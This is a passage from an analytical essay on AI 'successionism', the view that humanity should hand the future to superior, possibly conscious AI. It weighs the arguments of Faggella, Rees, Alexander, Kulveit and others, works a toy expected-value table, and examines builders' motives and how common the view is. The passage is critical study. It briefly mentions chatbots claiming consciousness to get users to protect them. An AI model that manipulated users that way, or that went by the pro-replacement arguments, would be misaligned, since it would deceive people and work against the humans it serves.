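Faggella told Koetsier, in *After AGI with Dan Faggella*, that people get much more richness out of life than "the wiggling amino acid" did, and that there is presumably as much again to be had above us. He borrows the philosopher Spinoza's term "potentia" for the power he hopes will blossom into the galaxy. He doesn't expect people to have much say by then, just as goldfinches don't set our policies on criminal law. He said it would be very hard to run a society that way.

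His criteria for worthiness have varied. His written definition, given by Sutner in *A vision of an AI future that might not include humans*, requires a worthy successor to surpass humanity as a whole in capability, intelligence, power to survive "and (subsequently) moral value". At a 2025 symposium in San Francisco, he named two traits, consciousness and autopoiesis. Autopoiesis is a term from biology for the way living things produce and maintain themselves, and he stretches it to include the power to evolve and generate new kinds of experience.

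These two definitions could apply to different machines. The word "subsequently" implies that moral value follows from capability, intelligence and survival, which would leave Faggella fully exposed to Price's charge. Alexander's paperclip maker would score very well on all three. The later definition excludes it because it feels nothing, so moral value under that definition depends mostly on consciousness.

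Faggella opposes a hasty handover for much the same reason. He told Koetsier that he didn't believe a worthy successor would "come automatically" if developers took the first thing that "smells like strong AI" and ran it on a vast number of chips. He sorts opinions in a grid by goal and by method. The goals are to preserve humanity as it is, to enhance humans but keep them at the centre, or to ascend beyond them. The methods are strict control, collaboration between countries, or open development without regulation. He favours ascent through collaboration, with enough coordination to avoid an arms race, though he thinks it may make sense to stay with enhanced humans for a while.

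Even with a slow handover, the most Faggella hopes for is that the great intelligence will upload us into a "sugar cube" of computing hardware, where we would experience a trillion years of bliss in perhaps six hours of Earth time, until the intelligence found a more productive use for the cube. He calls this charity. It is a more honest picture than Moravec's gentle retirement, and it would probably put off many people who like the image of the flame.

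Martin Rees, the British cosmologist and former president of the Royal Society, accepts succession more cautiously. In the podcast episode *Martin Rees*, Faggella sums up Rees's view as "If They're Conscious, We Should Step Aside". The wording is Faggella's, but Rees had written something close to it in his book *On the Future* (2018). He thought the posthuman future would seem bleak if the machines were zombies, with no inner life, but asked why we should not welcome their "future hegemony" if they were conscious.

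In *Most Aliens May Be Artificial Intelligence, Not Life as We Know It*, the astronomer Rees considers the possibility that human intelligence is a brief phase before machines take over, which might explain why nobody has found aliens. He is much more worried about the near future. Emerj, Faggella's research firm, quotes him calling for early guidelines and for precautions against machines that "get out of control and take us over". Someone can consistently hope for conscious heirs in the distant future and want firm rules for today's laboratories, and this seems to be the most defensible form of the view.

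Both men make the handover depend on consciousness, which nobody knows how to detect in a machine. A system that has learned from billions of human sentences about feelings will produce similar sentences whether or not it feels anything. The evolution from amino acids to people doesn't help us detect consciousness in a machine either, because all of it took place in living bodies.

Alexander has other doubts about what a successor would be like. Consciousness might accompany only a tiny subset of useful ways to process information. A society of AIs might be a hive mind rather than separate individuals. Any intelligent machine would study physics, since it is useful for almost anything. But music may be an accident of how human brains developed, and strong optimisation for some other goal could remove it.

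Optimisation would also continue after the handover. A conscious successor might lose to rivals that devoted no resources to joy or curiosity, or it might give those things up to keep pace. By then humans would have no power to intervene. Faggella can reply that humanity's future isn't safe either, since people could destroy themselves or settle into permanent tyranny. That is a reason to want other conscious beings alongside humans, but a poor reason to replace humans, who are certainly conscious.

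### What a 10 percent chance is worth

A hypothetical example shows how easily the argument from the flame can outweigh such caution. Suppose humanity's whole future has a value of 1, and an AI has a 10 percent chance of being conscious. A conscious AI would have a value of 1,000, and an unconscious one would have none. Weighting each outcome by its probability gives a handover an expected value of 0.1 × 1,000 + 0.9 × 0 = 100. Replacing humanity therefore looks 100 times better than carrying on, even though it has a 90 percent chance of leaving a universe in which nobody feels anything.

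This result depends on the multiplier of 1,000. If the multiplier were 5, the expected value would be 0.5 and humanity should keep the future. The break-even multiplier is 10, or 1 divided by the probability. Supporters of a handover can offset any probability, however small, by choosing a larger multiplier. For example, a one-in-a-million chance of consciousness and a multiplier of a billion still give an expected value of 1,000.

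Nobody has measured such a number or knows what unit it would be in. Hoel argues in *How to prevent the coming inhuman future* that the further a civilisation departs from present-day humans, the less able we are to judge it, which would make the multiplier hardest to check where it is largest.

The calculation also adds up value across different beings, as though a gain to the AI could make up for a loss to us. Comparing four policies shows how much the answer depends on this assumption.

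| Policy | Value if the AI is conscious (10%) | Value if it isn't (90%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Don't build the AI | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Replace humanity with it | 1,000 | 0 | 100 |
| Test it first, and replace humanity only if it is conscious | 1,000 | 1 | 100.9 |
| Build it and keep humanity as well | 1,001 | 1 | 101 |

Keeping humanity scores highest, so even someone who adds up value this way has no reason to get rid of people for its own sake. But the margins are small. A perfect test for consciousness would remove a 90 percent risk of losing everything, yet it adds only 0.9 to the score. If getting rid of humans freed enough land and energy to make the AI's existence 2 percent more valuable, replacement would score 102 and become the best option.

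Many people think it is a mistake to add up happiness across individuals, because a benefit to one doesn't cancel a harm to another. Surgeons don't kill a healthy visitor to save five patients who need organs. On this view, no amount of AI happiness can justify the handover, because each person it harms has a claim that the AI's happiness doesn't satisfy.

Adding up happiness also causes problems with large populations. The philosopher Derek Parfit's Repugnant Conclusion is that for any flourishing population, there is a much larger one with more total happiness, even though every life in it is barely worth living. *Eigenism* (2026) restates this with a hundred trillion barely happy AIs in data centres, whose combined happiness exceeds that of human civilisation. To avoid this conclusion, the paper counts only "connected" wellbeing and gives most weight to individuals who bring something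 irreplaceable to their community. Near-identical copies share the credit for what they have in common, so making more of them adds very little.

This rule would block replacement by a warehouse of duplicate AIs, but not by AIs that were varied and closely connected to one another. If the same rule applied to suffering, a trillion tormented copies would be barely worse than a few, which is hard to believe.

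Faggella could say that he cares about the richness of experience, not the number of beings who have it. Robert Nozick challenged that kind of view in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), where he imagined a "utility monster" that gets vastly more pleasure out of everything than people do. Anyone who simply adds up pleasure would have to give the monster whatever it wants, even if that means sacrificing us. Most philosophers take this as a reason to doubt that adding up pleasure is the right way to decide what to do.

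### Valuable to whom?

Sigal Samuel, who wrote Vox's report on the successionists, asks of the supposedly more valuable AI, "valuable to whom?" Her question can be developed into an objection to any succession. Things have value to somebody, and stars and galaxies don't prefer one future to another, so "the universe" gains nothing when a smarter mind takes over. People who say it does are describing their own preferences about the future, which others don't have to share.

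If a superior AI could enjoy things, its life would be valuable to the AI itself. But an AI loses nothing if nobody builds it, whereas people who exist now have a great deal to lose if it replaces them.

This doesn't settle the question, since most people also think it would be a terrible loss if humanity had no more children, even though no child would suffer it. There does seem to be some reason to bring good lives into existence, but it is much weaker than the reason not to sacrifice people who are already here.

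The philosopher Shannon Vallor rejects the premise that these machines would be superior. In a 2024 essay in Noema magazine, she argued that calling AI "superhuman" devalues people, because the comparison works only if we first reduce people to performers of economically useful tasks. A machine without feelings or hopes doesn't exceed us in those respects, however productive it is. Rees and Faggella could agree with this, but her objection has less force against the successor they imagine, which would feel more than we do.

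Other critics say that people may favour humanity without claiming that it ranks highest. In Business Insider's account of the quarrel with Page, which Alexander quotes, Musk replied, "Well, yes, I am pro-human." The philosopher Bernard Williams defended much the same attitude in his essay "The Human Prejudice" (2006). He imagined benevolent, fair-minded aliens who come to rule us and conclude that the world would be better without us. He thought the right question to ask a human who agreed with them was "Which side are you on?"

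Loyalty to humanity resembles what parents feel when they rescue their own child first, without believing that their child is objectively worth more than the others. Racists also appeal to loyalty, as a successionist will point out, but loyalty to one race has usually served to justify harming another, while a person who refuses to be replaced isn't attacking anybody. Loyalty to humanity wouldn't justify torturing conscious machines for fun.

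Some go further and deny that a posthuman successor could have value that counts. Faggella told Koetsier that the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy sees the continuation of value in his own consciousness and his children's bloodline, and thinks no posthuman experience would make up for their loss. Hoel treats a recognisably human future as a moral principle that he doesn't derive from any other goal. This principle can't persuade someone who doesn't already share it, and it needs some account of how much change is too much, since people from the distant past might not recognise us.

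The Catholic Church has a religious reason to reject the whole comparison between humans and AI. Pope Leo XIV's encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas* (2026) defends human dignity in the age of AI. In Catholic teaching, people have dignity because God created them in his image and loves them. Dignity doesn't increase with intelligence or usefulness, so a newborn baby has as much of it as a Nobel laureate, and a more intelligent machine wouldn't outrank either of them. People also can't give up their dignity, so human extinction wouldn't be acceptable even if we voted for it.

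Someone who doesn't believe in God has no reason to accept that foundation. But many secular people also hold that all humans have equal worth regardless of ability, and they face the same difficulty if they rank humanity against AI by intelligence. Equal dignity rules out killing people or treating them as disposable, but it doesn't settle who should govern. People could perhaps keep their dignity under a wise machine, as they do under governments they didn't vote for.

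### A succession nobody voted for

Alexander admits to a "residual core of resistance" that would remain even if AIs proved to be conscious, distinct individuals who cared about art. To explain it, he imagines that scientists detect an alien fleet heading for Earth and learn that the aliens plan to kill everyone and take the planet's resources. The aliens are more advanced than us and presumably have hopes and dreams. He asks whether we should defeat them with a computer virus if we could.

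Alexander bets that even Page would support humanity against hostile aliens. He thinks it would be very strange to call a Native American "racist" for not wanting English colonists to wipe out Native Americans. The basic rights to life, liberty and property settle the case for him. He says, in effect, that aliens who would violate those rights "are not as superior to us as they think", and he would be most willing to accept replacement by an AI that didn't want to replace us by force.

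He objects to the manner of the succession, so a peaceful one could meet his objection. Jan Kulveit's *The Memetics of AI Successionism* raises the issue of consent more directly. The people who would be replaced have not agreed to it. A few thousand researchers and investors could make the change irreversible for eight billion others, most of whom have never heard the arguments for it. This would be wrong even if the arguments were good, just as a doctor who operates without permission wrongs the patient even if the operation succeeds.

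Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian computer scientist who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, calls the gamble "playing dice". Faggella told Koetsier that Bengio is open to an eventual ascent beyond humanity but wants it to be much more gradual. By Faggella's account, Bengio doesn't assume that the first thing to come out of an arms race will be a great blossoming of value, and he thinks we owe sympathy to people alive today. Faggella is summarizing an interview he conducted, and he has an interest in finding common ground. If his summary is accurate, Bengio objects to the odds and to who bears the risk, not to succession itself.

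Alexander doubts that people will merge with AI by default, although merging might seem to avoid the problem of replacement. People could have implanted swords or guns in their arms, but have sensibly chosen not to. Linking a brain to an AI closely enough to matter would require so much rewiring that it's unclear whether the brain would still be the same person's. He also thinks the combination would soon be worse than the AI alone. For about ten years after the computer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov at chess, teams of grandmasters and chess programs could beat programs playing alone, but now the human adds nothing.

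It's easy to demand that humanity consent to being replaced, but harder to define what would count as consent. If one person's refusal could stop any change, nothing could ever change. A simple majority seems far too little for something that could end the species. People not yet born can't vote, although parents and governments often make lasting decisions for them. A reasonable rule might be that the harder a decision is to undo, the wider the agreement it needs, and it's hard to think of a decision that would need wider agreement than replacing humanity.

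The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has a different idea of what a worthy successor would be. According to the description of his interview on Faggella's podcast, The Trajectory, it is a civilisation that grows wiser, with AIs as tools that help people think more clearly about what is good. Such a civilisation might one day decide to make way for something else, and it would be better able than ours to judge whether it should.

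AI might also succeed humanity without anyone deciding that it should. In Alexander's happier story, the humans who stay on Earth may die out because robot lovers are more fun than real relationships. Nobody uses force, and people get the relationships they choose without choosing to end the human race.

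## What motivates the people who hold this vision?

People who find the arguments for succession weak often look for other reasons people accept them. Critics have suggested that AI builders want to escape death, enjoy playing God, identify with the machines in films, need to feel like heroes, or seek power and money. None of these motives would show that the arguments are wrong, since people can reach true conclusions for bad reasons. But knowing builders' motives can help predict what they will do when following their principles would require sacrifice.

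Critics tend to assert these motives more confidently than the evidence supports. The most thorough fieldwork took place in the 1990s, and writers since then have mostly inferred motives from books, posts and interviews.

### Escaping the body

The historian David Noble, in *The Religion of Technology* (1997), traced Western enthusiasm for machines to Christian hopes of salvation. He found two old beliefs behind it: that the world would soon end, and that more knowledge could help people recover what Adam lost in Eden. He followed these beliefs from medieval monks through Isaac Newton and Joseph Priestley to the rocket engineer Wernher von Braun. Noble meant the connection to religion literally. In a passage that *Algorithms Who Art in Apps, Hallowed Be Thy Code* quotes, he writes that the whole enterprise "has been and remains suffused with religious belief".

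In his chapter on AI, "The Immortal Mind", Noble discusses Claude Shannon, Turing, Minsky, Moravec and others, and argues that AI researchers have often wanted a mind without a body as a step towards living forever. The AI historian Daniel Crevier had written that belief in survival after death is compatible with the idea that the mind arises from matter. Noble commented, "Christ was resurrected in a new body; why not a machine?"

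Noble traces these hopes to devout men such as Newton and Priestley, but a programmer in San Francisco who has never been to church may hold them without sharing that faith. People can inherit a phrase without the feeling that first went with it, as atheists do when they say "goodbye", which began as "God be with you".

In *Apocalyptic AI*, the religion scholar Robert Geraci (2008) lists three features of early Jewish and Christian writing about the end of the world: a feeling of not belonging in this world, a longing for a heavenly new one, and the transformation of people so they can live there in purified bodies. Geraci (2010), in *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI*, finds all three in the books of Moravec and Kurzweil. The books describe bodies that learn slowly, forget quickly and die, and Moravec calls the "wanton loss of knowledge and function" the worst aspect of personal death.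 They then describe a world where technology lets minds live forever as software and even bring back the dead by simulating them in enough detail. Almost all the writers Geraci discusses reject the God of the Bible.

Kurzweil hopes to bring back his father, Fredric, a conductor and composer who died of heart disease in 1970, when Kurzweil was 22. He has kept boxes of his father's letters, music and other papers, and in the documentary *Transcendent Man* (2009) he talks about using them to recreate his father with AI. His own statements are much better evidence that he wants to defeat death than any likeness between his books and the Book of Revelation.

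The wish to escape death explains much more about Kurzweil, who expects people to merge with machines, than about those who would hand the future to machines built from scratch. Sutton offers people alive today no way to avoid death, and the most Faggella hopes for is a few hours as an uploaded mind in hardware the size of a sugar cube. Even Moravec, who popularized uploading, doesn't want it for himself.

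Geraci also writes that these authors use themes of salvation to give their books "cultural authority". If he is right, the religious pattern may reflect what American readers respond to rather than what the authors long for.

Geraci was a visiting researcher at Carnegie Mellon's Robotics Institute, according to the podcast Hunger for Wholeness, and his book *Apocalyptic AI* draws on interviews with roboticists, AI researchers and devotees of the online world Second Life. On the podcast, he recalled looking at roboticists and thinking that "they're doing their own religion". When the host asked whether they knew it, he mentioned Moravec's books and his own impression that Moravec's wife was a pastor. Moravec, who was working at a start-up that designed warehouse robots, wrote in an email that he was too busy making the future happen to talk about it, Geraci recalls in *Engineering Prophecies*.

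Geraci's comparison with Japan is the nearest thing to a test of the religious explanation. Shinto, Japan's indigenous religion, attributes spiritual power to trees, rocks and manufactured objects as well as to gods. In the early days of industrial robots, Shinto priests often performed rituals when factories installed them. The Japanese roboticist Minoru Asada says that people there think of a machine as "a friend or partner". Geraci concludes that a society's religious background helps shape what its people hope for from robots. But Japan differs from America in many other ways. A better test would compare American engineers who grew up in churches that preach the end of the world with colleagues who didn't. If the two groups found uploading equally attractive, the religious explanation would look much weaker.

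Later writers have mostly gone back to comparing texts. In *The AI Apocalypse*, Thelot (2026) finds the same six stages in religious prophecy and in talk about AI: a flawed world, a prophecy, a time of troubles, a threat to everyone's survival, a rescue and a utopia. Many disaster films have much the same plot. Thelot also suggests that warnings about AI matter less for policy than as an expression of "repressed ancient anxieties". That doesn't follow from the similarity, because a warning can resemble the Book of Revelation and still be correct.

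In *Why Silicon Valley's Vision of the AI Future Should Worry You*, Bucar (2026) argues that technology leaders' eschatology, their beliefs about how history ends, is shaping AI development out of public view. The claim would be more important if true, but confirming it would require finding a decision that a believer made and an equally ambitious unbeliever would not have made.

In an interview quoted in *Algorithms Who Art in Apps, Hallowed Be Thy Code*, Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist who has worked inside the industry, describes technical people who reject traditional religion, look for something more scientific, and then recreate the old superstitions. His account is more plausible than Noble's for today's builders because it can explain religious behaviour in people who had no religious upbringing. It is also harder to test, since almost any strong hope about the future could count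 as a recreated superstition.

### God to a small universe

In *Silicon Valley's Obsession With AI Looks a Lot Like Religion*, Epstein recalls that his teacher, the atheist rabbi Sherwin Wine, used to say that there was no God, but that he had never said there wouldn't be one in the future. The entrepreneur Bryan Johnson thinks that time has come. "We are creating God in the form of superintelligence," he told an interviewer, according to Coda Story. People who talk like this may care less about reaching heaven than about creating a god.

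The best evidence on the pleasure of creating life is in *Silicon Second Nature* (1998), by the anthropologist Stefan Helmreich. In the 1990s he did fieldwork at the Santa Fe Institute in New Mexico among researchers in artificial life, who write programs that copy themselves, mutate and compete. Some of the researchers regarded the programs as really alive. Helmreich's dissertation, *Anthropology Inside and Outside the Looking-Glass Worlds of Artificial Life* (1995), combines interviews and observation with close study of a few simulations. In one of these, Tierra, the biologist Tom Ray released a single self-copying program, which he called the ancestor, into a computer's memory and let its descendants evolve.

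"I feel like God; in fact, I am God to the universes I create," one artificial life researcher told Helmreich. More than 90 percent of people in the field were men, and many simulations began with a program called Adam. One scientist said he made artificial worlds partly because he was frustrated that, as a man, he couldn't create life "naturally". Another jokingly thanked his wife and their first son, who was born at about the same time as individual number 15653 in his simulation. Some researchers also said the work had given them a somewhat spiritual sense of the world, according to *Scientists who need to get ALife* (1999), a Times Higher Education review of Helmreich's book.

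Helmreich concluded that the researchers were retelling the biblical story in which a male God creates life alone, by speaking. He put great emphasis on the word "seed", which programmers use for whatever starts a process, and connected it with semen. Ray read a draft and was furious. In a reply printed in the book, he complains that Helmreich never learned what the word meant to him, and that Helmreich would have argued the same thesis whoever he had studied.

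Ray has a point. Helmreich sees heterosexual assumptions in programs that mix code from two parents, and a masculine bias in a program whose creatures have no sexes, so it's hard to see what sort of program would have counted as evidence against Helmreich's interpretation.

The researchers' own remarks are better evidence than his interpretation of their vocabulary, though they too need careful reading. Most of the researchers were committed atheists who enjoyed making fun of religion, so "I am God" was probably partly a joke. It was also a fair description of the job, since whoever writes a simulation decides its laws.

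One man said he envied women's ability to give birth, but nobody has shown that his feeling is common. The fact that most characters who create AI in films are men is evidence about screenwriters rather than technology leaders. If such envy were an important motive, the creator-god vision should appeal less to women who build AI than to men in the same jobs, and a survey could check this.

A bigger difficulty in applying Helmreich's findings to superintelligence is that his researchers could end their universes by pressing a key. A builder who enjoys playing God has a reason to keep that power. To want the creation to take over, the builder would need something more like a parent's pride, which Moravec tried to encourage when he called robots our children.

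### Favourite machines and sweet problems

Lanier has also suggested that people in AI identify with the machines in science fiction films. If he is right, this would explain why a person might side with machines against his own species, which most other motives don't explain. But this is one insider's impression of his colleagues, and most viewers of *The Terminator* presumably side with the humans.

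The heads of AI companies say they admire gentler fiction, in which humans and AIs coexist. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has called Iain M. Banks's *Culture* series "the best picture of a post-AGI future" (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches people in all areas). Amodei refers to the same novels in *Machines of Loving Grace*, and they are Musk's favourite too.

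Several of Helmreich's researchers also said that science fiction had inspired them, and more than one mentioned Stanisław Lem's *The Cyberiad*, in which a character builds a miniature kingdom out of mathematics. There is no reason to doubt these first-hand reports, but the ambition may have come first, because people who already want to build minds will look for novels about it. A diary or early letter that showed someone's ambitions before and after reading Banks would be better evidence than tributes from people who are already famous.

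Curiosity probably motivates more of the work. In 2015 a New Yorker reporter heard the philosopher Nick Bostrom ask Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, why he did research that he expected governments to misuse. Hinton said that he could give the usual arguments, but "the truth is that the prospect of discovery is too sweet." People seldom invent a motive that makes them look irresponsible, so this is unusually good evidence.

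Sutton's career also fits the curiosity explanation well. He dismisses the methods that have made other people rich and has started a small company to pursue his own. A researcher who dropped an absorbing problem as soon as a duller one paid better would count against this explanation, and the big laboratories surely employ some. But curiosity explains only why people build AI, not what they expect it to become. Hinton wanted to know how minds work, and he could want that whether he expected AI to be a tool, a god or a disaster.

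### Meaning it

Some people who say that succession would be good may have thought about it and believe it. Sutton has defended much the same position for eleven years, often to audiences who disliked it, and has had little to gain from doing so.

*Silicon Valley has embraced a strange new faith* (Shullenberger, 2026) reports that Eliezer Yudkowsky, as a teenager, called the pursuit of superintelligence "the Interim Meaning of Life" and a "temporary definition of Good". He wanted it for its own sake. He later became one of the fiercest opponents of building it because he came to think that it would probably kill everyone. Shullenberger presents this as a story about faith, but conviction explains it more easily. If Yudkowsky had mainly wanted salvation or importance, he could have kept getting both from his first position.

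Sincerity is hardest to judge when a belief requires no sacrifice. The laboratory researcher who told Vox's reporter that he was "okay with" human extinction gave up nothing by saying so, and his view let him carry on with his job in good spirits. Jan Kulveit's explanation starts with this convenience.

### The builder's dilemma

In *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, Kulveit argues that most people who work on making AI more capable know the basic case for its danger. If machines become far more powerful than people, it's hard to see why people would stay in control. Almost everybody also wants to be the hero of their own story, so what these builders know about the danger of their work conflicts with how they see themselves.

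Psychologists call this discomfort cognitive dissonance. Kulveit describes it in terms of predictive processing, the theory that the brain constantly predicts what will happen and tries to reduce its errors. An idea can catch on because it predicts the world well, as does the idea that a certain kind of dark cloud means rain. It can also catch on because it stops two of a person's beliefs from clashing, whether or not it is true. When many people feel the same clash, an idea that relieves it tends to spread among them. Nobody has to design the idea, because people recombine old ones all the time and listeners repeat the few results that make them feel better.

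He lists four more sources of discomfort around AI. Becoming obsolete is sad, and extinction is dreadful to think about. People like to be on the winning side of history. And after several centuries in which technology mostly made life better, they find it hard to believe that the next advance could be a catastrophe. A very successful ideology would let AI builders believe that they are heroes, that history is on their side and that the future will be good. Successionism does all of this, so an engineer who feared that he was helping to end humanity can instead believe that he is helping to create its child.

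Kulveit thinks that people assemble the ideology from existing ideas. Some belittle humanity, as when Faggella writes about "dumb apes". Others raise the moral standing of AI or present its victory as destiny. Others celebrate strength, and Kulveit cites Andreessen's paraphrase of Filippo Marinetti, who wrote the manifesto of Italian Futurism and co-wrote that of Fascism. Chatbots may now also spread such ideas. A chatbot that claims to be conscious can lead a user to protect it, but companies train their products to seem harmless, so he expects chatbots to talk about partnership more than replacement.

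He thinks successionism is less common among builders than other justifications for their work. Many tell themselves that it's better for the good guys to build AI first, that they have to be close to the work to make it safe, or that the risk is small.

Kulveit supports the theory with quotations from successionists and their allies. The quotations show that the ideas exist and would be comforting, but not that anyone adopted them for comfort. His premise about what builders believe gained some support in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. Coxon had spent three years on the early training of models there and at OpenAI. He wrote that his colleagues in the industry "earnestly believe" AI could wipe out humanity before the decade ends (Solnit, 2026, *Yes They Want to Kill Us*). Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed and put the chance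 of human extinction this decade above 10 percent (Gilman, 2026, *Immanentizing the Eschaton, Nerd Edition*).

Some builders do feel the danger that Kulveit describes, but at least two of them didn't need successionism to deal with it. Coxon left, and another Anthropic employee whom Gilman cites said that competitive pressure keeps people building.

Kulveit also expects the discomfort to be strongest among the people closest to developing advanced AI, and to grow as advanced AI gets nearer. This part of his theory is testable, since successionism should then be more common among people who train large models than among science fiction fans, and should be spreading. Sutton doesn't fit the pattern well. He was defending succession in 2015, when he thought human-level AI might well be 25 years away, and he has never sounded frightened of it.

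Readers raised this and other objections under the essay. One reader thought Kulveit had assumed successionists were like him. They may take it for granted that progress is good and never feel fear or sadness, in which case they have no conflict to relieve. Interviewers could look into this by asking successionists how they felt about AI before they became successionists.

Another reader called it bad form to psychologise political opponents before responding to their arguments. Kulveit says at the start that he will look at why the ideas spread, regardless of whether they are true. But he also calls them false and dangerous, and leaves his counterarguments to an appendix. Someone could finish the main essay convinced that successionists are fooling themselves without having read a good reason to think they are wrong.

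The same reader added that one could write nearly the same essay about AI safety. People who warn about AI also get to be heroes, and Tyler Cowen has suggested that they enjoy feeling that they hold an enormously important secret. Kulveit conceded much of this and replied that he had somewhat similar concerns about the spread of "doom" and many notes on it. His theory might be right about both groups, in which case it gives no reason to favor one group's view over the other's.

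A reader also objected that hardly any belief would survive if people had to distrust every belief that comforts them. The reader thought that reasoning about value and consciousness plays a substantial part in why most successionists hold their view. Kulveit answered that these ideas don't help people predict or coordinate anything, and that almost no philosophers endorse the forms of successionism he has in mind. He said questions about ultimate value are so hard that people can find profound-sounding reasons for nearly any answer they already like. This reply is reasonable, but it works only if the arguments for succession are bad, which psychology can't establish.

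### A strategy for power

In his December 2025 essay *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, James O'Sullivan, who lectures in digital humanities at University College Cork, calls the prophecy of superintelligence "less a warning about machines than a strategy for power".

An executive who warns that AI could kill everyone sounds like the person to consult about preventing it. If he is also building humanity's last invention, investors needn't worry about next year's profits, and governments may hesitate to slow him down in case somebody worse builds it first. O'Sullivan thinks this helps to explain why Microsoft invested $13 billion in OpenAI. He is suspicious of the usual forecast that human-level AI is five to 20 years away, because he thinks that is near enough to attract money and far enough off to delay accountability. Meanwhile, he argues, politicians neglect people whom AI already harms,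 such as warehouse workers whose every movement is directed by an algorithm.

O'Sullivan's main example is OpenAI's crisis of November 2023. The board dismissed Altman over doubts about his candour. Employees whom the company had recruited with talk of saving humanity signed a letter threatening to leave unless he came back, and Microsoft offered to hire them all. Within days Altman had returned and the board members who opposed him were leaving. O'Sullivan concludes that it was never about humanity, only about profit. The episode clearly shows who had the power but reveals less about motives, because an employee who thought Altman was the best person to carry out the mission would have signed the same letter as one who was thinking about money.

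O'Sullivan infers motives from who benefits, which is risky because people can benefit from a claim that is true, as dentists often do when they tell patients they have cavities. He also treats superintelligence as speculation with little science behind it. That view has been harder to defend since July 2026, when staff at the leading laboratories announced that their employers believed they were close to automating AI research.

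Coxon says that many AI executives and senior researchers choose their words in the press "to sound sensible" and express fear when nobody is recording. This suggests that their warnings are not mainly advertising, since if they were, AI leaders ought to be calmer in private than in public. Some people promptly suggested that Coxon's resignation was a publicity stunt, which Solnit takes as a sign of how little the public trusts anyone in the industry. Coxon is only one witness, but he was in a position to know and was leaving when he made the claim.

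Talk of replacing humanity is an odd way to sell software, because customers want help with their work and voters want their children to have a future. A company that cared only about money would say it makes tools, as Altman now says of OpenAI. People who still defend succession under their own names tend to have less to sell.

O'Sullivan could reply that companies address more than one audience. The idea of a godlike machine may alarm the public and still excite investors and recruits. Solnit notes that destructive power is still power, and that many people find power exciting. Researchers could check whether companies tailor their message in this way by comparing what a company tells its customers with what it tells potential investors. The political theorist Schwarz (2025), in *Conjuring the End*, thinks that prophecy and power now go together. She observes that after Donald Trump's re-election,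 technology leaders became more open about their influence, while some, including Thiel, talked about apocalypse and renewal.

Liberal Currents' *Elon Musk's Artificial God* makes a more personal version of the argument, claiming that Musk and his peers want AI to shield them from any hint that they live in a society. Norbert Wiener similarly suspected that the gadget worshippers of the 1960s liked machines because machines don't answer back. Neither claim is based on anything these people have admitted.

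### Which motive goes with which version

Power and money are most plausible as motives for the domesticated version of the vision, in which AI remains a tool. A tool's owner can charge for it and control it, whereas a god or an heir would not serve shareholders. An executive who wants to rule through a machine has good reason to oppose one that would rule by itself. The desire for wealth may lead someone to build a successor by accident, but it doesn't explain why they would welcome one.

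The wish to escape death fits the transhumanist hopes of people like Kurzweil, who need a machine with almost divine abilities that still cares what happens to them. The pleasure of creation fits any talk of gods, including Musk's remark that humans are gods to his robots, and people can feel it while still wanting the robots to work for them.

Only a few of the proposed motives could make someone want a successor that leaves no room for him: moral conviction, a deep identification with machines, or pride like a parent's. For these motives in particular, the evidence comes mostly from a handful of individuals describing themselves.

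The relief from guilt that Kulveit describes doesn't explain why someone holds one version of the vision rather than another. A worried engineer can feel like a hero for bringing humanity's heir into the world or for working at the most careful company in the race. It is also hard to tell whether relief or conviction motivates people, since both lead them to say the same things and they may not know themselves.

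Faith and salesmanship are just as hard to separate in Musk's case. He has predicted that money won't matter in 2036. Kahn (2026), in *Technofuturism is an Apocalyptic Religion That Wants to Kill Us All*, first took this as an economic forecast, then decided it was both a sales pitch and a religious vision. Musk could fully believe the prediction and still be glad that it helps his companies.

People's motives are easier to judge when they conflict. A successionist who gave up a fortune to hasten the handover would be more convincing than one who is getting rich from it. So would an executive who published a forecast that hurt his own company. Coxon did give up his job to say what he believed, though Kulveit's critics might point out that this also made him the hero.

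## How common is the view, and has it changed any decisions?

Nobody knows what share of AI researchers would welcome succession. No published survey seems to have asked them, and the commonly repeated estimates are insiders' impressions, based on the people they know.

Jaron Lanier thinks that few people hold the view. He told the Wall Street Journal that the people who want humanity to get out of the way "happen to be positioned in stations of great influence", in remarks that Landymore quotes. He also said such people feel that anyone who favours humans over AI has caught "a reprehensible mind virus". Lanier knows the industry well, but it's hard to name people who fit his description. Sutton, the most distinguished holder of the view, has never run a big company's AI work. Page has had that kind of power, but he stepped down as chief executive of Google's parent company in 2019, and his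 opinions are known mostly through other people's accounts.

Sigal Samuel goes further in *The people who want AI to replace humanity*, the newsletter version of her Vox report, writing that successionism "is not a fringe view" and is "becoming highly influential". Her main evidence is the guest list at Faggella's symposium, which included laboratory staff and people from policy institutes. Attendance is weak evidence of agreement, since Brad Carson went to disagree.

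Other writers make similar claims but add little support for Samuel's. Chin and colleagues say that ideas of AI succession have gained momentum, but they cite her. Truthdig calls the view "fairly widespread within Silicon Valley" and gives Page as an example. Teslo's report from San Francisco is independent, but it concerns handover.

AI Frontiers' *Suicidal Compassion* argues that a large fraction of people in AI development lean towards utilitarianism, the view that we should maximise total wellbeing, and that this could lead them to recommend replacing humans with happier machines. Even if that many do lean utilitarian, we can't infer from that how many are successionists. A utilitarian may doubt that machines can be happy, or think that a future with both humans and happy machines would be better still.

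### Where "5 to 10 percent" comes from

In the comments on Alexander's essay *Should The Future Be Human?* at Astral Codex Ten, one reader asks another whether they aren't angry at "the 5-10% of people in AI development" who would find it acceptable for AI to supplant us, but gives no source for the figure.

The closest thing to a source is an estimate an AI safety researcher published in October 2024, nine months after Alexander's essay. He thought more than 1 percent of AI developers, and perhaps as many as 10 percent, would be okay with causing human extinction to serve other goals. He based this on conversations with hundreds of colleagues, many of whom had told him that humanity probably didn't deserve to survive. Nothing connects his estimate to the reader's comment, which may well be older.

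His estimate is worth more than an unsourced comment because he says how he arrived at it, but his sample wasn't random. People who knew of his interest in the subject may have been more likely to raise it with him, and he may remember the startling conversations best. He also defines successionism broadly, to include people who see AIs as humanity's children, people who are angry at humanity for its treatment of other species, and people so fixed on their own goals that they don't care what happens afterwards. Someone in the last group may have no opinion about whether machines deserve the future.

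The range is also wide. In a laboratory with 2,000 employees, 1 percent would be 20 people, who might never have met one another, and 10 percent would be 200, who could make up a good part of the research staff.

### Why the extinction surveys don't help

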